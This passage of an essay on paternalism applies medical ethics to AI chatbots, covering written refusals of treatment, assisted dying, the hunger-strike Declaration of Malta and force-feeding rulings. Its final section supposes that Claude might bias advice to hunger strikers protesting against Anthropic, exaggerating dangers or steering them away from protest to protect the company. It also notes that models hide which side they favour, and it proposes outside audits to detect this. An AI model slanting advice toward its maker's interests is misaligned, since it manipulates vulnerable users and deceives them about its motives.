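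This is a sensible division of labor. Patients often hold back questions that they think are too trivial for a busy doctor, and a chatbot can take as many as they have. But Allen and colleagues describe a design and report no trial of it, so their paper doesn't show how many warning signs a model would miss or wrongly report. They also recognize that a model might subtly steer patients. And if the patient uses the chatbot at home, a mother like Miss T's could be sitting beside them, so the doctor would still need to see the patient alone.

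### Help with a letter of refusal

Suppose a woman who is about to have an operation asks a general-purpose chatbot to help her put in writing that she refuses any blood transfusion, even if she would die without one. The chatbot can check whether she is mistaken about the facts and whether someone is pressuring her, but it should handle her values differently.

The chatbot can ask what she thinks will happen if she loses a lot of blood. If she answers that the surgeons can always use salt water instead, she has been misled in much the same way as Miss T. It should then explain that such fluids replace lost volume but don't carry oxygen as blood does, and ask whether she would still refuse.

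The AI can check whether the patient is being pressured by asking who else has been involved in the decision and whether she could change her mind without anyone in her family finding out. She may not be alone when she answers, so it should also suggest asking to see a doctor or nurse in private, and explain that she doesn't have to give a reason.

If she says that accepting blood would be a grave sin, the chatbot has no error to correct. It can discuss her faith if she wants to, but she asked for a letter. If the chatbot makes her win a debate about scripture first, it is using its help as leverage. It should tell her once, plainly, that she could die, and then write the letter.

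Reasons for refusing treatment often combine factual beliefs and values. A man with a curable lymphoma may refuse chemotherapy because it "only buys a few months," which was true of his father's cancer but not of his. The chatbot should explain the difference and urge him to ask his oncologist about his own chances. He may then say he couldn't bear to live as his father did during treatment. That is a value, but it depends on a prediction about what treatment would be like. Kopelman wishes Cowart's doctors had encouraged him to meet disabled people who were living full and happy lives. The chatbot could similarly suggest talking to someone who has finished the same treatment. If the man has done that and still refuses, it should help him.

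Donaldson was dismayed by the hospital's refusal form, which he thought was designed mainly to protect the hospital, and he wanted such forms to bring the consequences forcibly to patients' attention. The woman's letter should therefore name the treatments she refuses, state whether she would refuse them if every alternative failed, and acknowledge that she may die. In England, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. If her refusal is valid and covers the situation, it counts as if she were making the decision at that moment with full capacity. If there is doubt, doctors may keep her alive while a court decides.

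When a chatbot helps a patient write a refusal of treatment, her doctor may take the chatbot's clear writing as evidence that she understands the decision. The chatbot should keep as much of her own wording as it can, and warn her that the doctors will probably ask her to explain the decision aloud.

The chatbot can leave the prognosis, the formal capacity assessment and the private conversation to the clinical team, who can examine the patient and reach her family. The team should also check her capacity before acting on the letter, so writing one for someone who lacks capacity does less harm than giving lethal information to someone in crisis. The chatbot can therefore help on weaker evidence of capacity. But because doctors often fail to notice that a patient lacks capacity, it should also advise her to ask the team to assess hers and record the result before the operation. If she lacks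 capacity, the team is then more likely to discover it, and if she has it, the record will make her refusal harder to challenge.

### When no clinician is involved

Suppose the man with lymphoma has stopped going to appointments and wants a written refusal to keep at home, witnessed by his brother. The Act requires a witness but not a medical assessment, so the chatbot may be the only one to ask what he knows about his illness before he signs.

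The chatbot should ask more questions than it would if an oncologist were seeing him every week, and say plainly that it can't replace one. It could offer to draft the document today and suggest that he sign it only after seeing a doctor. If he declines, but understands that his cancer is curable and his replies give no sign of pressure or illness distorting his judgment, the chatbot should still finish the draft, because he could otherwise copy a form from elsewhere that would probably be less clear about what he wants.

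If someone who has just taken an overdose asks a chatbot for a letter telling paramedics not to treat them, the chatbot should refuse and urge them to call an ambulance. The request looks like other refusals of treatment, but in an emergency there is no time to assess the person, and the reasons to doubt that a suicidal choice is voluntary apply in full.

### Assisted dying

A patient who refuses treatment is asking to be left alone, and doctors presume that they have capacity. But when a patient asks for help to die, doctors have to confirm capacity first. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, reports that a finding that the patient has capacity is the central precondition in every jurisdiction that allows assisted dying.

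Oregon's Death with Dignity Act covers adults expected to die within six months. They must ask twice aloud and once in writing, in front of two witnesses. Two clinicians must confirm the diagnosis and that the patient is capable and acting voluntarily. If they suspect a mental disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, they must refer the patient for counseling. Canada requires a written request signed before an independent witness, and two independent practitioners must each find the person eligible. If the person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, the assessment must last at least 90 days. The person can withdraw at any time and must normally consent again just before the procedure.

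These rules resemble the ones Feinberg wanted. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), he argued that the right to life includes the right to die, just as the right to travel includes the right to stay at home. Others may therefore interfere with someone's choice to die only to find out whether it is "genuinely voluntary, hence truly mine." He also distinguished waiving a right from giving it up. Someone who gives up the right to life puts their survival permanently in another person's power, and Feinberg had the same doubts about proving that choice voluntary as he did about slavery contracts. Someone who requests euthanasia only waives the right and can change their mind until the last moment, so the chance to withdraw matters as much as the number of signatures.

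Requiring repeated requests guards against haste, but not against a long depression or sustained pressure from a relative who stands to inherit. Independent assessors are meant to check for these problems and can meet the person alone, but a chatbot can do neither well.

When someone asks how assisted dying works where they live, a chatbot may explain who qualifies, whom to approach and how long it takes. It doesn't first have to test whether the wish to die is voluntary, because it can rely on the procedure to do that before anyone receives the drugs. The chatbot should check the current rules, since they change, and mention palliative care as information the person may want. If the user isn't ill and is asking in the middle of the night after a breakup, it should also ask directly about suicidal thoughts.

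A chatbot should not help people bypass the assessment procedure. The rule against describing a method still applies to the drugs that clinics use, even if the person would qualify, because they could use the answer to end their life without being assessed. A chatbot also should not help an applicant rehearse answers that hide depression or a relative's threats, since assessors can only protect people who answer honestly.

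## Hunger strikes

A person on hunger strike refuses food to put pressure on someone else. They may be as calm and competent as any patient who refuses treatment. But a long fast can damage the brain, so they may lose the ability to decide whether to continue the strike.

*Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody* (Reyes 1998), which draws on Red Cross doctors' visits to prisoners, defines a real hunger striker as someone who actually fasts, does so voluntarily, and has a specific purpose. The purpose distinguishes the strike from suicide, because a striker wants a concession and would normally eat again after getting it. In Feinberg's terms, most strikers risk death rather than seek it. Some are prepared to die if their demand is refused, but they would still prefer to have it met. The presumption that a suicidal choice is nonvoluntary therefore doesn't automatically apply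 to hunger strikers.

Not everyone who claims to be on hunger strike fits this description. Reyes describes prisoners who stop eating after a wife asks for a divorce or their children stop visiting. They draw little attention to it, and may call it a hunger strike mainly to give their despair a nobler reason. Reyes thinks this can come close to attempted suicide. Staff can easily miss these cases. The Brook House Inquiry, which investigated a British immigration removal centre, found that staff did not routinely consider safeguards for vulnerable people when detainees refused food, even when the refusal should have raised concerns about suicide.

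### Starving in secret

An eating disorder can look like a hunger strike in a chat. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user says they hate how fat they are and asks how to starve themselves without making it obvious to others. OpenAI wants the model to sympathize, say that starving and hiding it is neither healthy nor sustainable, and offer "alternative ways to get to what you want."

The secrecy strongly suggests that this is not a hunger strike, because a strike can only put pressure on people who know about it. The user also has no demand that another person could grant. The model is right not to help with the hiding, because that would cut the user off from the people most likely to notice an illness. But the approved reply accepts the goal of losing weight without question, though the user may already be dangerously thin. A better reply would ask how much they have been eating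 and whether they have felt faint, and encourage them to see a doctor.

Many messages don't show why the user is fasting. A hunger striker, a suicidal person and someone with anorexia could all ask when going without food becomes dangerous. The chatbot could ask who knows about the fast and what would make the user eat again. A striker can usually name a demand and someone who could meet it. If the user would keep fasting even if the demand were met, the protest isn't the only reason for the fast.

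Someone with a history of anorexia may sincerely oppose a war and also find that a protest gives them a respectable reason not to eat. *Redesigning Prison Healthcare*, a paper on prison medicine in Italy, points out that a diagnosis doesn't settle whether a person is capable of making this decision. The chatbot should ask what part the anorexia plays in the plan to strike, and urge them to discuss it with a doctor who knows about both.

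### What a long fast does

Hunger strikers mean different things by fasting. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a strike by asylum seekers in Germany, distinguishes partial fasts, in which people take sugar and vitamins with their drinks, from total fasts on fluids alone and dry fasts without water. A dry fast kills within about a week, while people of normal weight survive a total fast for two to three months on average. The number of days on a striker's sign is therefore of little use in judging the risk unless one also knows what they are drinking.

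Short fasts seem to have little effect on thinking. *Food for thought*, a study of fasting and cognitive ability, reports that some earlier studies found an effect and others did not, and that the effects found tend to be small. So a hunger striker's statement on the first or second day deserves as much trust as anyone else's.

Later in a hunger strike, a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) can cause Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder that brings confusion, abnormal eye movements and unsteady walking. About two to three weeks of poor nutrition can produce the deficiency, according to the case report *Refeeding Syndrome and Non-Alcoholic Wernicke's Encephalopathy in a Middle-aged Male*. Strikers who take thiamine may avoid it for longer, so there is no fixed day on which strikers lose decision-making capacity.

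The German study also lists amnesia, delusions and psychotic episodes among the possible effects of fasting, but it is unclear how often they occur. Lederman and Voo (2021), in *The Minnesota Starvation Experiment and Force Feeding of Prisoners*, criticize a paper by Daniel Fessler that others repeatedly cite as evidence that hunger strikes impair the mind. The German study cites it too. Fessler relied partly on an experiment in Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, which Lederman and Voo consider unethical and scientifically weak. Its volunteers also lived on reduced rations for months, whereas many strikers stop eating altogether. The scientific objections, unlike the ethical one, cast doubt on the findings and are a good reason to examine each striker instead of assuming that everyone loses capacity by a certain week.

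Eating again is dangerous too. In refeeding syndrome, a starved body that suddenly receives food can run dangerously low on phosphate, potassium and magnesium. *A Clinician’s View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome* warns that refeeding can also bring on Wernicke's encephalopathy within two or three days, and that giving sugar without thiamine increases the risk. Thiamine doesn't prevent the low mineral levels, according to *Thiamine Use in Hospitalized Patients*. Someone who ends a long strike alone at night by eating a large meal may be in serious danger while believing the danger has passed.

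### The Declaration of Malta

The main ethical guidance for doctors is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017). Under the declaration, doctors should first assess the striker's mental capacity and take a medical history. They should explain the likely damage in plain language, describe how fluids and thiamine can reduce or delay it, and ask the striker to say what they have understood.

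Doctors should hold these conversations where nobody else, including other detainees, can hear, and use interpreters who have no connection to the authorities. They should ask every day whether the striker wants to continue and what treatment the striker wants once unable to communicate. They should also find out whether the striker would fast to the death if the demands are not met.

The answers can become advance instructions. If a striker's refusal of treatment was informed and voluntary, doctors must follow it even after the striker loses competence. They may generally set it aside only if the situation has since changed radically. If they seriously doubt what the striker intended, for example because comrades may have dictated the words, they must treat the instructions with great caution. If there are no instructions or other record of the striker's wishes, doctors may feed an incompetent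 striker to save their life or prevent severe, permanent disability.

Force-feeding a competent striker is "never ethically acceptable," and doctors may not pressure strikers to eat by threatening them or making medical care depend on ending the fast.

These rules are soft paternalism in almost exactly Feinberg's sense, since doctors check whether the refusal is voluntary and, if it is, abide by it. In rare cases, the association allows doctors to override advance instructions that they think were given under duress. If the striker recovers and still wants to fast, doctors should respect that decision. The first rescue gives the striker a chance to speak freely, but repeating it after a free and competent refusal would be hard paternalism.

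### Courts that allow force-feeding

Some courts give the state more power. In *Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that force-feeding a detainee who consciously refuses food is not in principle inhuman or degrading if its aim is to save the person's life. But the state must convincingly show a medical need, follow proper procedures, and avoid excessive cruelty when feeding the person. The court ruled that Ukraine had tortured the detainee by force-feeding him without showing a medical need, using handcuffs, a device to hold his mouth open and a rubber tube.

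In *McNabb v. Department of Corrections* (2008), the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld a policy of force-feeding prisoners whose refusal to eat endangered them. The court relied partly on the state's interests in preserving life and keeping prisons orderly. English law is closer to the Declaration of Malta. In *Home Secretary v. Robb* (1995), Mr Justice Thorpe held that a prison could lawfully respect a competent prisoner's refusal of food. AVID, which supports people in immigration detention, likewise says that British officials should never force detainees to accept food or fluid.

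The best argument for allowing force-feeding is that a state that locks people up takes on responsibility for keeping them alive. Prisoners can't leave, choose their own doctor or protest in the street. But the prison can meet that responsibility by offering food and good medical care. Force-feeding a competent prisoner who has refused both is hard paternalism if officials do it for the prisoner's sake. If they do it to keep order or avoid a scandal, it isn't paternalism and needs a different defense.

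Officials may not be honest about which reason they have, since they are often the people the striker wants to pressure. Wei and Brendel (2010), in *Psychiatry and Hunger Strikes*, identify a similar danger, that governments may use psychiatrists for purposes other than treatment. Wei and Brendel still think psychiatrists should play a critical part in assessing strikers.

### Words spoken before the crisis

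In 1981, Bobby Sands and nine other Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland. They wanted, among other things, to wear their own clothes. The British authorities didn't force-feed them. But when strikers lost consciousness, their families could ask doctors to treat them, and by the autumn several had. The strike collapsed in October, and a few days later the government let prisoners wear their own clothes.

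A mother who saves her unconscious son from dying on hunger strike may be overriding what he told her while he could still speak. She may also know that he was never sure, or that he feared what his comrades would think. Under the current Declaration of Malta, doctors would ask what he had said in private, and any informed and voluntary instruction he had given would prevail over his family's wishes.

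A simple example shows why the earlier statement may deserve more weight. Suppose clear-headed strikers express their settled wishes correctly 95 percent of the time, and confused ones only half the time. If 98 percent of strikers are clear-headed in the first week, the share of statements from that week that are correct is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 94%

If only 60 percent are clear-headed late in the strike, the figure falls to 77 percent. But the calculation applies only when nobody knows whether a particular striker is confused. If a doctor examines a woman on day 45 and finds her able to decide, her latest statement should count, whether she wants to stop or to go on.

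Early statements also have weaknesses, because a striker on the second day has not yet experienced the sixth week and may expect the authorities to give in long before then. Daily confirmation helps by adding statements made with more experience while the striker is still competent. Like the repeated requests required for assisted dying, it guards against haste better than against coercion.

When a confused hunger striker asks for food, the request may be a real change of mind or only an effect of hunger on the brain. If doctors feed someone who wanted to continue, the person can resume the strike after recovering, though a rescue they had refused still wrongs them. But someone who had changed their mind may die if doctors withhold food. Doctors should therefore accept the request unless the striker had clearly said in advance that such a request should not count.

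### Pressure from comrades, guards and a public vow

Prisoners who strike in groups may not be free to opt out. Reyes reports that a group's leaders sometimes "volunteer" a man who would never have chosen to fast. Guards can pressure a prisoner to stop or to continue, and their taunts may push one who was ready to compromise into holding out. Families may beg a doctor to end the strike, or insist that nobody interfere with it.

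A recent British strike shows how little outsiders can tell about such pressure. The strikers were eight prisoners linked to the campaign group Palestine Action, most of them awaiting trial over alleged actions at an arms company's site or an air base. Wight reports in *On Hunger Strike* that they demanded immediate bail, uncensored communications, documents for their defense, and an end to both the ban on Palestine Action and the company's British operations. The last strikers stopped on January 14, 2026. Fox reports in *Palestine Action-linked protesters end their weeks-long UK hunger strike* that Heba Muraisi had refused food for 73 days and Kamran Ahmed for 66. Human Rights Watch's *Acquittal of Palestine Action Protesters Spotlights UK's Protest Crackdown* (2026) gives 72 days for Muraisi, who was still awaiting trial that February.

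Williamson (2026), in *Palestine Action Prisoners End Hunger Strike*, reports that the strikers said they ended the protest because some of their key demands had been met. This suggests that they had been risking death rather than seeking it. Some had stopped or paused weeks earlier, and one, who has diabetes, fasted only on alternate days. People in the group could evidently leave or do less, which is a good sign, though it doesn't show how hard it would have been for the last two to stop.

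Many of these prisoners had been held longer than the normal limit. This mistreatment shouldn't be treated as coercing them into fasting, although Feinberg counts some wrongfully caused hardships as coercion. If mistreatment made a strike involuntary, a prison could gain the right to force-feed people by treating them badly. The authorities should deal with the mistreatment and then ask whether the prisoner still wants to fast.

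A public vow puts pressure on a hunger striker even without threats from others, because stopping can feel like letting everyone down. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Claude's maker, to demand that it stop developing dangerous AI. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he said he would continue until Anthropic's chief executive agreed to meet him. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet were also fasting, outside Google DeepMind in London, and Reichstadter and Sheremet encouraged each other by video call.

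Encouragement isn't coercion, and people may reasonably bind themselves by a promise, but a striker may end up continuing only because stopping would be embarrassing. Trazzi showed that a striker can stop without abandoning the cause. After fainting, he ended his fast on the advice of two doctors and announced that the movement would go on without it. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Reichstadter ended his own fast after 30 days.

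### What a chatbot should do for a striker

Prisoners rarely have access to a chatbot, so questions about hunger strikes are more likely to come from people protesting in public or from prisoners' relatives. Suppose a woman on the fourth day of a public fast asks which symptoms she should worry about. The chatbot should tell her that fainting, drowsiness, confusion, double vision and unsteady walking all call for urgent medical help. It should also advise her to have regular examinations and explain why she shouldn't end a long fast without a doctor. It should explain this now because she may be unable to follow the explanation later.

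This information protects her even if her story is false, because someone with anorexia also needs to know that confusion is an emergency. The chatbot can give the warnings first and ask about the protest afterwards. It should be more careful with advice that would mainly help someone prolong or hide a fast. If her replies suggest a genuine strike, it can discuss the likely course of the fast as a doctor would. If they suggest despair or an eating disorder, it should tell her that it won't help prolong the fast, and turn to what is troubling her.

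If a company trained its model to treat every fast as self-harm, hunger strikers would either remain as ignorant of the danger as the novice climber or have to learn about refeeding from one another.

Suppose she next asks for help with an advance instruction. The chatbot should ask whether anyone else wants her to sign it and whether she could refuse without losing her place in the group. It can then help her state:

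- which measures she refuses, such as tube feeding, fluids through a drip or resuscitation
- whether the refusal still applies if she is unconscious or might die
- which concessions would end the strike, and what should happen if she wins only some of them
- whether a request for food should count if she is confused when she makes it

On the last point, the chatbot should recommend that it count and explain why, but leave the choice to her. As with the letter refusing blood, she should see a doctor alone and have her competence recorded. The doctor can also update the record of her wishes as the fast continues. The chatbot should tell her to check the local law, because officials in Washington State, for example, may be able to override a prisoner's document.

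On day 38 she writes again. Her earlier messages were clear, but in this one she asks what day it is, mentions juice and ends with "tell them no." She may be refusing the juice, medical treatment or a journalist's request for an interview. The chatbot shouldn't treat these words as a decision to go on fasting or as agreement to stop. It should use short sentences, ask who is with her and tell her to have that person call an ambulance at once. It shouldn't tell her to drink the juice, since sugar can be dangerous before she has had thiamine.

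Getting medical help doesn't override her refusal of food, because doctors can examine her, read her instruction and follow it. If she is alone, the chatbot can do little unless she has named someone it may contact, so on the first day it should suggest that she choose a friend to check on her every morning and keep a copy of the instruction. A friend who then calls a doctor on day 38 is doing what she asked while she was well.

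### When the striker is protesting against the chatbot's maker

Another strike began outside Anthropic's offices on November 23, 2026. Davis reports that Elliot Callender wants the company to stop work on AI that improves itself, stop training and developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) reports that Callender, who is 22, was on day ten on December 2. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Ferreira (2026) quotes the remark that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if the fast had to last more than 40 days. But Callender has also set health limits for stopping, much as a climber sets a time to turn back.

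If a striker in this position asks Claude for advice, Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it would benefit if the striker went home. A death at its door would be a disaster for the company as well as for the striker's family. Claude could exaggerate the dangers or keep suggesting gentler forms of protest, which would look like concern for the striker but might protect the company's reputation instead. Claude could also make the opposite mistake and be too slow to tell a confused striker to get help, if the company were afraid of seeming to silence its critics.

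Prison doctors face a similar conflict between their employer and their patient. The World Medical Association tells them that their main duty is to the patient and that they must be frank about the limits of what they can do. A doctor who can't respect a striker's refusal must say so at the outset and refer the striker to one who can. Claude should likewise say early on that the protest is against Anthropic, the company that made it, and recommend a doctor with no connection to Anthropic. It should give the medical facts without arguing against the cause. If the striker asks whether the protest is wise, Claude can discuss arguments on both sides and suggest getting a second opinion.

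Confidentiality matters more than usual here. A striker who asks about fainting also reveals how much longer the protest is likely to last, which the company's lawyers and press officers would like to know. Anthropic should not let them see such conversations. If its safety staff can read a flagged conversation, the striker should know that before describing any symptoms.

Disclosure alone won't remove a hidden bias. Pradhan and colleagues found that models arguing against a user's position usually don't reveal that they favor a side. Outside auditors could test Claude for such bias by sending it hundreds of pairs of messages from imaginary hunger strikers, identical except that the target is Anthropic in one and a rival AI company, a bank or a prison in the other. They could compare how often Claude urges the striker to stop, how serious it makes the dangers sound and how readily it helps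 with an advance instruction. The answers should differ only in the disclosure about who made Claude and the advice to find an independent doctor.
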